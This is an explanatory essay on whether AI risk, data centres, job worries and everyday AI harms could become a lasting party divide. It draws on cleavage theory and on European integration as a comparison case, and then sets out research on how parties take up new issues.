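# Which political actors take up AI risk and harms, and whether AI becomes a lasting divide between parties

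## What a cleavage is, and which worries about AI enter politics

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of election campaigns and parliamentary bills in several democracies during 2026, and observers now ask whether it will shape competition between political parties for decades or fade as most controversies do. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that the US Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI runs. In Britain, the Labour legislator Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, declined to support a ban, but on 30 November he told a committee of MPs that nations must rally behind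 one principle, permanent human control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Opinions differ on whether AI will become a lasting divide between parties. Freedman (2026) titled a guest post published by the polling firm Focaldata *AI as the next political divide*. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, thinks that AI cuts across party lines in the United States. *The Politics of AI*, a 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the gaps in AI use between Democrats and Republicans to their jobs and skills, and rejects the phrase "ideological cleavage" as a description of those gaps. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cleavage, a term that political scientists use more strictly than commentators do.

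### The vocabulary of party competition

A party system is the set of parties in a country and the way they compete. In the US, for example, two parties hold nearly every seat in Congress, while the Dutch parliament has so many parties that governments always need a coalition. A party family is a group of parties in different countries with similar origins and programmes. Britain's Labour Party and Germany's Social Democrats belong to one family, and green parties in various countries belong to another.

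A position is where a party or voter stands on an issue, and salience is how much attention they give it compared with other issues. Most people have a position on whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, but the issue has low salience, so hardly anyone chooses a party because of it.

AI was in much the same state until recently. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents shown no political message beforehand, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, but neither subject was prominent in parties' platforms or social media posts. The paper suggests that parties held back partly because nobody could tell which voters would gain and which would lose. Two years later, Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how fast the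 salience of AI had grown since he took office in July (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Politicisation is the process by which an issue gains attention, draws in more actors and divides them. Face masks went through it in 2020, when American parties and neighbours began to quarrel over what had been an item of hospital equipment. All three parts are needed, since an issue can gain attention without dividing anyone. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same end, such as short hospital waiting lists, and parties compete over who can deliver it.

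### The three elements of a cleavage

The idea of a cleavage comes from Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, who argued in 1967 that Western Europe's party systems grew out of four old conflicts. The building of national states set the centre against outlying regions and the state against the church. The industrial revolution set the countryside against the towns and workers against employers. Parties formed around these conflicts and outlived the circumstances that produced them, so Lipset and Rokkan could describe the party systems of the 1960s as more or less frozen.

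Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair defined "cleavage" in 1990 more precisely than earlier work had, and *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century* (Crulli and Emanuele, 2025) turns their definition into a three-part test. A conflict must divide people into distinct social groups. Members of each group must share values and a sense of identity. And an organisation, usually a party, must represent each group in politics. If the first two conditions are met but the third is not, Crulli and Emanuele call the conflict a latent cleavage, meaning that it has not entered politics or has dropped out of it.

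Class voting shows how the parts of a cleavage reinforce one another. Industrial workers sold their labour, often in the same factories and towns. Unions and workers' benefit societies turned that shared position into an identity well before socialist parties existed. The parties then drew members and votes from these organisations and brought workers' demands into parliament. A young worker joined the union because his coworkers had, learned there to think of himself as working class, and so voted for a socialist party.

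Hooghe and Marks, in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, offer a way to measure the link between group and party. Let S be a group's share of all voters, A the share of the group that votes for a given party, and V the party's share of the whole vote. The group's share of the party's own voters, C, is then

C = (S × A) / V

and the Party Cleavage Index is C − S, the amount by which the party over-represents the group. In their example workers make up 60 per cent of voters, 40 per cent of workers back a socialist party, and the party wins 30 per cent of the vote. So C is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 80 per cent, and the index is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If workers had voted socialist at the same rate as everyone else, A would have equalled V and the index would have been zero, however many workers the party attracted. A party may therefore win a great many votes on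 an issue without having any cleavage beneath it.

Whether a cleavage forms also depends on how easily people can leave the group. Kriesi (2010), in *Restructuration of Partisan Politics and the Emergence of a New Cleavage*, follows Bartolini in arguing that cleavages formed where leaving was hard. Somebody who can escape a bad situation alone, by moving or retraining, has less reason to act with others. Kriesi's example is a young man who fails to get a job because of his foreign surname. He cannot solve that alone, so he may look for a solution as a member of a group or give up on politics.

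Western European politics has two main lines of conflict. The left–right dimension is the older divide, over economic redistribution and the role of the state. The GAL–TAN dimension sets green, alternative and libertarian parties against traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. It covers immigration, gay rights and the environment, and disputes over European integration came to largely follow it too. Crulli and Emanuele applied their three tests to survey data from seven countries and found that class conflict still mattered most to people's identities, but that GAL–TAN now also qualified as a cleavage. Hooghe and Marks find that GAL parties draw disproportionately on people with higher education and TAN parties on people without it, about as strongly as social democrats drew on workers in Norway, Britain and Germany in the 1950s.

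Scholars disagree about what counts as a cleavage. Hooghe and Marks regard a durable tie between a social group and a party as the core, and think such a tie can form without existing organisations such as unions. Kriesi is open to the idea that shared values now define the groups more than occupation or schooling does. Another school doubts that the concept fits modern politics at all. In *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues say this school sees electorates as fluid, with politicians winning voters over issue by issue. They reply that voters do move between parties but seldom leave their ideological bloc. Under the strict definition, a movement against AI would need something like unions and a shared name for its members to count as a cleavage, while under the looser one it would be enough for one social group to keep voting for the same side because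 of AI.

### Passing controversies and quarrels inside parties

A controversy can fill the news for two years without changing how people vote. Bartolini, as reported by Kriesi, has terms for conflicts with only two of the three elements of a cleavage, including "social divide" and "political divide". In a social divide, people share interests and an outlook but have no organisation. Illustrators who resent losing commissions to image generators might be an example. A political divide has a shared outlook and an organisation but no particular social group as its base. The campaign against superintelligence looks more like a political divide, because its supporters share convictions and have legislators and a lobby, but need not have anything else in common.

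When a party's own supporters disagree about an issue, voters can't express that disagreement by choosing between parties, and leaders have good reason to keep the subject quiet. Voters may also agree with the other side on an issue without changing their vote. CBS News exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For AI to become a cleavage, worries like theirs would have to outweigh existing party loyalties, or the parties would have to sort themselves until those worries and loyalties lined up.

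### Four kinds of worry about AI

People who say they worry about AI may mean quite different things, and which politicians will listen depends on what they mean. The worries fall roughly into four kinds.

Catastrophic risk is the danger that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in both Britain and the United States have proposed bans on this ground. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system able to do serious damage to national security because it can displace or bypass the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Everybody would bear this harm, including the people who build the systems. Any party can easily take up the worry because no constituency wants the harm, but it is hard to build a party on because no constituency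 would suffer more than the rest. Preventing the harm is close to a valence issue, meaning one where nearly everyone wants the same outcome. The dispute is over how likely the danger is and whether to accept slower progress for the sake of safety, and a ban puts off ministers who are counting on AI for growth.

Worries about work have clearer victims, though it is not settled who they will be. Earlier automation fell hardest on manual workers. In UnHerd's *The AI jobs-apocalypse is here* (2026), the newly exposed are office workers with degrees, who did well out of the internet and globalisation. A poll by the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollsters Ipsos, reported by Semafor, suggests a divide by income instead: four in ten Americans earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, against 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000. If junior lawyers and call-centre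 staff both lose out, they will not start with a neighbourhood, a union or a party in common. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) looks beyond job loss to closer monitoring by employers, the loss of skills and the question of who keeps the gains from higher productivity. These themes are familiar to the left but awkward for parties close to business, which can more readily talk about growth and competitiveness.

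Data centres produce the most tangible complaints. Their use of land and water affects the neighbours, and customers well beyond the site may pay more for electricity. GZERO Media noted that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after tying high utility bills to a demand that data centres "pay their fair share". A politician can take up these complaints without a view on whether AI might escape human control, or even on whether it is a good thing. Nor does this require a national programme, because local officials decide on planning permission. But these officials may want the tax revenue, and a national government that wants to lead in AI needs data centres to be built somewhere.

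The last kind covers rights and everyday harms: chatbots that are bad for children, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), and surveillance. These harms affect different people and draw in different politicians. Parents fear for their children, people shown in deepfakes lose control of their reputations, and people watched by the police or an employer lose privacy. AllSides carried an account of American social conservatives demanding controls on what their children can access online. According to Chueri and Törnberg, green and left legislators in Germany pressed for rights to an explanation and to human oversight when software makes decisions about workers. Both groups want rules, but the conservatives are concerned with family and morals and the Germans with the power of employers, and neither argument appeals much to the other's supporters.

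Chueri and Törnberg explain such patterns by noting that parties compete over a new technology using the political vocabularies they already have. Money can also divide allies. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, distinguishes two groups of American campaigners. One fears catastrophe, and its political network received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. The other is populist and wants the industry's money to become a political liability. Both favour regulation, but a candidate who accepts help from the first group takes the industry-backed support that the second campaigns against.

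Some politicians and writers treat these worries as a single political cause. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has warned that Americans could lose nearly 100 million jobs to AI, sponsored a moratorium on new data centres and co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, imagines a coalition of people angry about jobs, electricity prices, local building and privacy. Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, proposes that the argument in American politics is better understood as populism against institutions than as humans against machines. That framing could give people with these separate worries the shared identity they lack, but it would leave out many who worry about catastrophic risk, including people who work in AI companies and in government.

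### Central and peripheral actors

Who raises a worry affects what happens to it. Central actors are governments, the parties that regularly govern, and the leaders of those parties. Peripheral actors are parties that have not governed (challenger parties), legislators without office who defy their party line, and movements outside parliament. A party can be a central actor while in opposition, as the British Conservatives are, because they expect to return to government. Whether a party is in office also affects how it presents AI. Chueri and Törnberg find that governing parties are more likely to present AI at work as an opportunity and opposition parties are more likely to present it as a threat, even within the same party family.

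The British bill involved both kinds of actor. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, drafted it, and Sobel, a legislator from the governing party, introduced it. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords then asked Burnham to back it, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It was a private member's bill, which a legislator brings without government sponsorship. Such bills seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* treats them mainly as a way to draw attention to a subject and put pressure on ministers. Peripheral actors can use them to make an issue more salient, but they need a central actor to change the law.

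## How European integration became a lasting divide between parties

European integration is the process by which states have handed powers to common institutions, now those of the European Union (EU). For its first forty years, it rarely decided how people voted. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the EU against the advice of their prime minister, and by then most countries in Western Europe had parties that won votes largely by opposing integration and immigration. European integration is the best recent example of an issue that began as a technical matter for governments and became a lasting divide between parties, so it is a good comparison for AI.

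### Agreement in government and opposition at the edges

The first treaties caused arguments. Hooghe and Marks (2009) recall in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* that French Gaullists and Communists opposed one of them in the early 1950s, while most of the Christian democratic MRP supported it and the Socialists split. Later agreements dealt with matters such as customs duties and farm prices, and few voters followed them. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold, writing in 1970, called the public mood a permissive consensus, meaning that most people mildly approved or did not care, so governments could go ahead without asking them. The parties that took turns in office had all helped negotiate the agreements, so a voter who disliked them could seldom do much about it at an election.

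Opposition to European integration came mainly from parties with little prospect of governing, which lose little by opposing treaties they are unlikely to have to negotiate. Taggart (1998), in *A touchstone of dissent*, surveyed Eurosceptic parties, those that doubted or rejected integration, in the EU's member states and Norway. He sorted the opposition into single-issue parties, protest parties, established parties and factions within established parties. Protest parties were the most common type. Their ideologies varied widely, but they were all at the edge of the party system, and Taggart concluded that they often used Europe to set themselves apart from the parties at the centre. Established parties tended to express doubts only through factions.

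Support for European integration is highest among parties in the centre and lowest at both ends of the left-right scale, forming an inverted U on a graph. Prosser (2016), in *Dimensionality, ideology and party positions towards European integration*, describes this as a consistent finding of the research. In 1984, however, support rose from left to right because nearly all the opposition came from the economic left, according to Bakker, de Vries and colleagues (2012) in *Measuring party positions in Europe*. By 1992 the populist right also opposed integration.

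Bakker and colleagues run the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which academics place each party's leadership on a set of scales. The integration scale goes from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). In the 2010 round 343 experts replied, about a third of those contacted. The survey also shows why the two ends of the curve never formed an alliance. France's Communists and its Front National both opposed integration but were far apart on economics and culture. Radical left parties object that open markets hurt people who cannot move to where the jobs are, while radical right parties object to foreigners having a say over the nation.

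Around 2000, it was reasonable to think that European integration mattered little to party competition. The political scientist André Krouwel reviewed the research and reported that the major party families competed little over Europe. He cited Peter Mair's conclusion that integration had hardly affected party systems. Mair reached that conclusion eight years after governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which many scholars now regard as the turning point. This is a reason not to read too much into the early years of any issue, including AI.

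### From Maastricht to Brexit

The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, created a common currency, made it much easier to work in another member state and turned nationals of member states into EU citizens. Money and citizenship are closer to people's sense of nationhood than farm prices are. In *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (2017), Hooghe and Marks set Maastricht beside two other changes of the period: the collapse of the Soviet bloc, which in time allowed more than 100 million people to trade and move within the EU, and the founding of the World Trade Organization. In *Cleavage Theory* (2021), Marks, Attewell and colleagues also trace today's divide to the reforms of the 1990s, and argue that the later crises exposed a conflict that already existed.

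Referendums let voters express that conflict without abandoning their party, because somebody who always votes Socialist can vote No and go back to the Socialists at the next election. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992 and accepted a modified deal the next year. French voters approved the original treaty with only 51 per cent of the vote. In 2005 French and Dutch voters both rejected a proposed EU constitution that their governments and main opposition parties supported.

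Hooghe and Marks argued in 2009 that a constraining dissensus had replaced the permissive consensus, so leaders now had to take a divided public into account when they negotiated. Older theories had explained integration by its efficiency or by who gained economically. Hooghe and Marks argued that identity also mattered and was critical to the conflict over Europe. Economic gains such as cheaper imports do not compensate people who object to foreigners making their laws.

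Large parties still preferred to talk about other issues. Scholars had called Europe a "sleeping giant", an issue that voters had views on but parties left alone. Mair argued that the mainstream parties had deliberately suppressed the issue. In *Party competition on European issues in the 2024 EP elections*, Carteny, Braun and colleagues (2025) now call it an "active volcano".

The euro crisis, which began in 2010, kept European integration on the front pages for years. German voters strongly opposed bailouts, and Chancellor Angela Merkel held to the treaty clause that forbids countries to share one another's debts. Governments kept the currency afloat through small steps that avoided open debate. They based their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, on a two-line treaty amendment so that no country would need a referendum. Even so, the importance that parties gave to integration,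 as rated by experts in the Chapel Hill survey, rose from 4.60 out of 10 in 2006 to 5.93 in 2014, with Eurosceptic parties giving it the most. The migration crisis followed in 2015. The share of people across the EU who named immigration as one of their country's two most important issues rose from 15 per cent in spring 2014 to 28 per cent two years later, when only unemployment ranked higher.

Scholars disagree about how much all this changed policy. Andrew Moravcsik, who explains integration mainly by bargaining between governments, argues that politicisation has made little difference to what the EU does. The rescue fund supports his view, since governments got what they needed without a popular vote. In *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate*, Hooghe and Marks (2019) reply that radical nationalism has had a marked impact on the EU. Their strongest evidence is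 Brexit, because bargaining between governments is unlikely to have produced it.

Opponents of the Maastricht Treaty had founded the UK Independence Party (UKIP) in 1993. In British general elections, only the candidate who comes first in each constituency wins a seat, and in 2015 UKIP won about an eighth of the vote and only one seat. But Britain had used proportional representation for European Parliament elections since 1999, and UKIP came first in 2014. David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, had already promised a referendum on EU membership, partly to hold his own party together. He campaigned to remain and lost in 2016, by 52 per cent to 48.

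### How the issue moved from the edge to the centre

In most of Western Europe the large parties barely changed their positions on European integration, and they lost voters. Hooghe and Marks followed parties in 24 countries through the expert surveys from 1999 to 2014. From one survey to the next, 90 per cent of parties shifted by less than one point on the seven-point scale, and only a fifth shifted by more than one point over four surveys. They argue that a party's activists, its leaders and its long-standing reputation with voters constrain it, so it can adjust its position on one issue much more easily than on a whole bundle of them. In 2014 only 7 of 112 mainstream parties leaned against integration. Social democrats, Christian democrats, conservatives and liberals together averaged 75 per cent of the vote in each country's first election after 2000, but only 64 per cent in its most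 recent election by the end of 2016.

Experts may be placing parties by their long-standing reputations rather than their latest manifestos, and studies of manifestos do find more movement. Hooghe and Marks accept this, but note that voters who place the parties also see little change. The Greens are a more serious exception to this stability. In 1999 they were on average neutral or sceptical about integration, but by 2010 every Green party in the western member states surveyed was in favour. The Irish Greens moved from 2.3 to 5.0 on the scale. Bakker and colleagues suggest that Greens came to see the EU as a way to pass environmental policy, and that supporting it suited their opposition to the populist right on immigration. So the two poles did not form at the same time, and a party can settle its position on a new issue years after its rivals.

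Where the electoral system lets small parties in, challenger parties could build on the issue of Europe. In Britain and France, which have the highest barriers to new parties, more of the dispute took place inside the established ones. Experts scored each party's internal dissent over Europe from 0 (completely united) to 10 (extremely divided). For 2014, the British Conservatives got 7.3, more than any other party named in the paper, and France's main conservative party, the UMP, got 5.8. Conservatives are prone to this dissent because they want both open markets and national sovereignty, and integration brings those aims into conflict. Parties with middling positions on integration had the most dissent.

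Party leaders could not easily wait for the quarrel over European integration to pass, because decisions about it kept coming. European elections took place every five years, and governing parties repeatedly had to vote for new treaties, the admission of new countries or bailouts. Each time, their opponents could point to the vote.

Challenger parties also tied European integration to other issues. In 2014 the correlation between a party's position on integration and its position on immigration was 0.33 among mainstream parties and 0.82 among radical right and green parties (1 would be a perfect match). A Christian democrat could favour both the EU and strict border controls with little sense of contradiction. For the radical right, however, both questions were about protecting the nation from outsiders, so anger about one helped keep the other a political issue.

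### The social base

Hooghe and Marks give two reasons for the education gap between green and nationalist voters. People with qualifications find it easier to earn a secure living when borders are open, and education tends to make people more comfortable with other ways of life. Voters also differ by occupation, with social and cultural professionals leaning towards the green side and production workers, especially men, towards the nationalist one. In later work, Hooghe and Marks add that most people's educational path is fixed by their late teens or soon after, and is hard to change. In the countries they studied, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with post-secondary education rose from 19.2 per cent in 1975 to 44.5 per cent in 2023.

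Education itself may not make people more open to other countries. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that those who go to university are already more open before they arrive. But this makes little difference to whether a social group backs a party, as long as the group keeps voting the same way.

Social background explains only a small part of how people vote, and this was also true of the classic cleavages. Education, occupation, sex, age and living in the city or the country together account for around 10 per cent of the variation in voting for radical right and green parties. A study of 15 democracies in the heyday of class politics found that occupation explained 4.9 per cent of the variation in party choice in the median country, and religion 8.0 per cent. *A Cleavage Perspective on European Party Competition* (Marks, Attewell and colleagues, 2019) used eight rounds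 of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2016, and found that green and TAN voters had more structured party preferences than supporters of the mainstream parties.

People can share a level of schooling without identifying as a group. Bornschier and colleagues studied how social position relates to group identity with a survey of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They argue that a party's appeal to a group only works on people who already think of themselves as belonging together, or who at least see the world in similar ways. In all four countries, they found evidence of the same cleavage between universalist values and particularist values, which put the home community first. Similar group identities connected social position to party blocs in each country. Electoral rules alone can't explain the divide, because the countries have very different institutions. Switzerland,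 for example, has proportional elections and frequent referendums, while Britain has neither. The survey is better evidence for the cultural divide as a whole than for Europe's part in it.

### Whether integration became a cleavage of its own

The main objection to using European integration as a yardstick is that a broader cultural conflict absorbed it. A Lund University summary of the 1999 to 2019 expert surveys describes an increasingly strong link between parties' cultural ideology and their positions on Europe. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) extends the series to 2024 and refers to a transnational cleavage combining integration and immigration. On this view, a voter's opinion of the EU is one more sign of whether they are on the green, alternative and libertarian (GAL) side or the traditional, authoritarian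 and nationalist (TAN) side.

Crulli and Emanuele asked 10,701 people in spring 2024 to take sides in eight conflicts, including whether society should be ethnically homogeneous or cosmopolitan. Of those on the cosmopolitan side, 59 per cent thought the conflict important and 62 per cent identified with others who agreed with them, compared with 45 and 39 per cent of those who favoured ethnic homogeneity. This conflict and those over gay rights and the environment divided people along similar lines, and people trusted similar parties on them. The conflict between skilled and unskilled workers did not fit this pattern. Unskilled workers tended to name radical left and green parties as the ones that represented them, whereas they should have looked to the radical right if globalisation had produced a single camp of losers. Crulli and Emanuele therefore reject the idea of one transnational cleavage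 with both a cultural and an economic side.

None of their eight conflicts was about the EU, so the survey can't show whether people see Europe as a separate question. The cultural conflict also seems to have a weak social base in their data, since graduates make up 35.2 per cent of cosmopolitans, only 3.1 points more than in the whole sample. But they grouped people by opinion, while Hooghe and Marks look at who votes for each party, and a party can get many of its votes from graduates even if opinions differ less by education.

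Hooghe and Marks answer the objection that European integration was absorbed into a broader divide. In their account, a cleavage always consists of issues that might otherwise be unconnected and that parties have joined into one programme. The class cleavage, for example, covered pensions and strike law as well as wages. They also expect new divides to add to old ones without replacing them, which is why countries differ so much. In southern Europe, the euro crisis mostly strengthened the old conflict over economic redistribution, and radical left parties gained. The objection seems right that integration alone was never the cleavage, but the reply explains why integration still lasted as an issue. Once it was part of a larger outlook, it could affect how people voted without being in the news. AI could last in the same way without ever becoming most voters' main concern, though it would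 then be hard to say how much of the divide was about AI.

### Conditions for a durable divide

Integration did not follow the same route everywhere. In Central and Eastern Europe, as Meijers (2017) notes, major governing parties have themselves been Eurosceptic, so the issue did not have to travel in from the edge. It was also slow. Twenty-four years passed between the signing of Maastricht and the British referendum. A single case can't prove which of its features were necessary, but these are the ones that did most to turn integration into a lasting divide in Western Europe:

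1. The underlying change was permanent, and many people could not easily escape its effects.
2. The parties that usually governed agreed with one another, which left outsiders free to gain by objecting.
3. Large parties could not follow their discontented voters without splitting or giving up something they had long stood for.
4. Decisions kept coming that forced parties to vote yes or no, and some of them went to a referendum.
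5. The issue fitted with others, above all immigration, that the same voters already cared about.
6. Each side drew on a social group, marked out by education and occupation, whose members had some sense of belonging together.

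## How parties take a position on a new technology

Most large parties settled their positions on European integration while few voters were paying attention, and decades later found those positions hard to change. Many parties are now at a similarly early stage with AI. Research on other issues suggests a rough order of events. Parties avoid a subject on which none of them has a reputation until an actor with little to lose raises it. The larger parties then ignore, oppose or copy that actor. Each party explains the subject in terms of what it already believes, and its voters gradually adopt its view. The steps can overlap, and scholars disagree about who starts the process.

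### Why parties wait

Issue ownership is a party's reputation among voters as the one best able to handle an issue. Lemke, Trein and Varone divide it into association and competence in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*. For example, voters may know that a green party cares most about the climate and still doubt that it could run an energy system. A party wants elections to be decided by the issues it owns. Raising an unfamiliar technology takes time away from those issues, and the party's leader may find that voters trust a rival more to handle it.

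König and Wenzelburger (2019), in *Why parties take up digitization in their manifestos*, studied why some parties took the risk of addressing digitization when it was still a marginal topic, using elections in eight Western European countries between 2010 and 2018. Parties gave it more space if they had a record on it from their time in government, if they had more to lose from things staying as they were, and if the subject suited their programme. A party that laid broadband cables while in office can show competence more easily by pointing to them than by making promises. Siewert and König (2019), in *On digital front-runners and late-comers*, found in German state elections that parties with more resources said more about digitization.

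On this evidence, established parties may well be the first to talk about a technology. But a party can do that without starting an argument. For example, it can devote pages of its manifesto to digital skills without saying anything a rival would dispute.

### Issue entrepreneurship

*Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition* (Hobolt and de Vries 2015) tries to explain which parties start the argument over a new issue. A party is an issue entrepreneur when it campaigns on an issue that other parties have largely ignored and takes a position well away from the mainstream one. This is risky because the new issue may split the party, put off some of its voters and make possible coalition partners wary. A party that has never been in government has no partners to lose, so it has the most reason to try. Hobolt and de Vries also expected parties that had just lost votes, and parties far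 from the average on the left–right dimension, to become issue entrepreneurs.

Their measure multiplies how much a party talks about an issue by how far it stands from the others:

E = s × (m − p)

Here s is the salience of European integration for the party, which experts rate from 1 (never mentioned) to 5 (its most important issue). The party's position, p, comes from the Chapel Hill survey's seven-point scale, on which higher numbers mean more support for integration, and m is the average position of all parties in the country that year. A high score means that a party both emphasises integration and is unusually sceptical of it.

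The following invented example uses AI instead of European integration. A position of 1 means strong opposition to rapid adoption of AI, and 7 means strong support. The four positions average 4.5.

| Invented party | Position (p) | Salience (s) | Score (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social democrats, in government | 5 | 2 | 2 × (4.5 − 5) = −1 |
| Liberals, their coalition partner | 5 | 4 | 4 × (4.5 − 5) = −2 |
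| Conservatives, the main opposition | 6 | 2 | 2 × (4.5 − 6) = −3 |
| New party, never in government | 2 | 4 | 4 × (4.5 − 2) = 10 |

The liberals talk about AI as much as the new party does, but they say roughly what everyone else says. If the new party kept its position but stopped mentioning AI, so that the issue's salience for it fell to 1, its score would drop to 2.5. If the conservatives instead moved from 6 to 3 to win votes, the average position would fall to 3.75. The new party's score would then fall from 10 to 7, even though it had changed nothing, because its position would stand out less.

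Hobolt and de Vries applied the measure to 160 parties in 14 Western European countries from 1984 to 2006. Other things being equal, parties that had never governed scored 1.33 points higher than parties in government, while opposition parties that had governed before scored only 0.01 higher. Losing votes made a smaller difference. A party that had just lost ten percentage points would score about 0.4 higher. Parties also pressed the issue of Europe more when their view of it was close to the average voter's, and outsiders pressed it less if they were internally divided. The experts' ratings covered only seven years of the period, so Hobolt and de Vries interpolated the rest, but the main results held without the interpolated years.

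*Exploiting the cracks* (2014), by van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, extends the data to 2010 and again finds that a party has to be out of office to exploit a divisive new issue, but that a party expecting to return to office will usually leave it alone. In *When dimensions collide* (2012), Hobolt and de Vries found that exploiting such an issue can win votes. According to de Vries and Hobolt's *Challenger Parties and Populism* (2020), successful challengers combine this strategy with attacks on the political establishment. Challengers in this sense include the first social democrats and the first greens as well as today's populists.

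The measure needs care when applied to AI. It counts only sceptical parties as entrepreneurs, which made sense for European integration because mainstream parties favoured it. A party that campaigned to abolish every rule on AI would get a negative score, however far its position was from those of other parties. A single scale also cannot represent the views of a politician who welcomes data centres but wants to ban superintelligence.

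### Ignoring, opposing or copying

The bigger parties largely determine what happens next. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, studied votes for green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. She argued that large parties affect how much an issue matters and which party owns it, whereas earlier theories treated competition as moving closer to a rival's position or further from it. Her model explained the new parties' results better than electoral rules or social conditions did.

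*The strategies of party competition*, a typology that builds on her work, calls the options dismissive, accommodative and adversarial. A dismissive party says nothing, hoping voters will conclude the issue is unimportant. An accommodative party copies the newcomer's position, so that voters who care about the issue can support it through a party with a real chance of governing. Britain's Conservatives did this in the 1970s by promising tighter immigration controls to win voters back from the National Front. An adversarial party attacks the newcomer, which keeps the issue in the news and strengthens the newcomer's claim to own it.

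Attacking a small party can still make sense if the votes it gains come from a rival. Social democrats may benefit from a loud quarrel with the radical right if its new voters come from the conservatives, and Meguid's later book describes how established parties have used small ones against their main rivals in this way. Similarly, a conservative party might denounce a left-wing campaign against data centres mainly to hurt the social democrats, whose supporters include both construction workers and environmentalists.

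Parties copy their rivals on technology too. After the Pirate Party, a new party devoted to internet freedoms, did well in German states, other parties gave digitization more space in their manifestos. Siewert and König found this change mostly among the Pirates' closest ideological competitors. It is less certain that copying wins the votes back. *When shifting backfires* studies mainstream parties that became more Eurosceptic in response to a radical right rival, and concludes that the shift can hurt them. Copying is probably safer early on, before voters see the newcomer as the party for that issue.

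### Fitting AI to what a party already believes

When a party has to speak about a new technology, it falls back on the vocabulary it already has. Governing parties also have good reason to present AI as useful and under control, because their ministers answer for economic growth, buy technology for public services and have to carry out the national AI strategy. Chueri and Törnberg draw this explanation from König and Wenzelburger, whose evidence concerns how much parties said about digital technology, not how favourably. The explanation is still consistent with that evidence, since a party that claims credit for introducing a technology would find it hard to call it a threat.

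German politics shows how being in government influences what parties say about AI. Lemke and colleagues analysed 6,421 statements about AI from parliament, government consultations and newspapers, made while Christian Democrats and Social Democrats governed together. In parliamentary debates, both parties stressed the same matters as the government's AI strategy, while the opposition brought up quite different ones. Coalition parties agree on a common programme and gain little by raising new subjects of their own. Some of these parties would probably change their tone on entering or leaving government, so statements from a single parliament are a weak guide to what a party family thinks.

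AI will not create a new divide if every party simply adds it to its old arguments. König (2025), in *AI in party competition*, asks whether AI follows the existing lines of conflict or departs from them. He also asks whether AI is a distinct issue at all, since it is spread over so many areas of policy. A dispute about hospital software belongs to health policy and one about facial recognition belongs to policing, and a voter could have firm views on both without having a view on AI.

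In the companion chapter *Politicising AI*, König argues that AI becomes a matter of dispute when people connect a system to social values, and that the clearest abuses often cause the least division. Nobody campaigns for software that makes sexual images of children, so a scandal about it may end in a law that all parties support. Ambiguous cases leave more room for dispute. Hiring software, for example, may be fairer than a prejudiced manager or may repeat old prejudices at scale, and when the evidence allows both readings, each side can keep its own view.

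An early answer to König's question comes from the 2024 European Parliament elections. Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025), in *New Issue, Old Topics*, found that AI was a secondary subject in that campaign and reinforced existing ideological divides, although parties broadly agreed on principles such as ethics and transparency. That was a single campaign, and AI has played a larger part in elections since. Güttel, in *Dimensions of Digital Futures*, notes that the best-known datasets on party politics do not cover AI.

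### Two-party systems and the cues voters follow

Where small parties can hardly win seats, disagreements over a new issue mostly take place inside the large ones, as they did over European integration in Britain and France. In the United States, people who care about a new issue do better to join one of the two large parties and win its nominations, so change usually begins with a faction within a party.

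Carmines and Stimson's 1986 paper, *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, explains how the parties came to divide over racial desegregation. The issue had split both parties internally, and southern Democrats in Congress fought civil rights laws that many northern Republicans supported. In the paper's theory, called issue evolution, a party that is losing under the current alignment has a reason to shift attention to a different issue. Members of Congress take clearer positions first. Voters then notice that the parties differ, come to like one party more or the other less, and some eventually change the party they identify with. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act, for president, so even voters who did not follow debates in Congress could see that the parties differed on civil rights.

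Hobolt and de Vries accept the idea that losers raise new issues, but they define losers differently. In a two-party system, the party out of power has a strong reason to look for a new issue. Where coalitions govern, a large opposition party may prefer to avoid raising one, to protect its chances of joining the next coalition.

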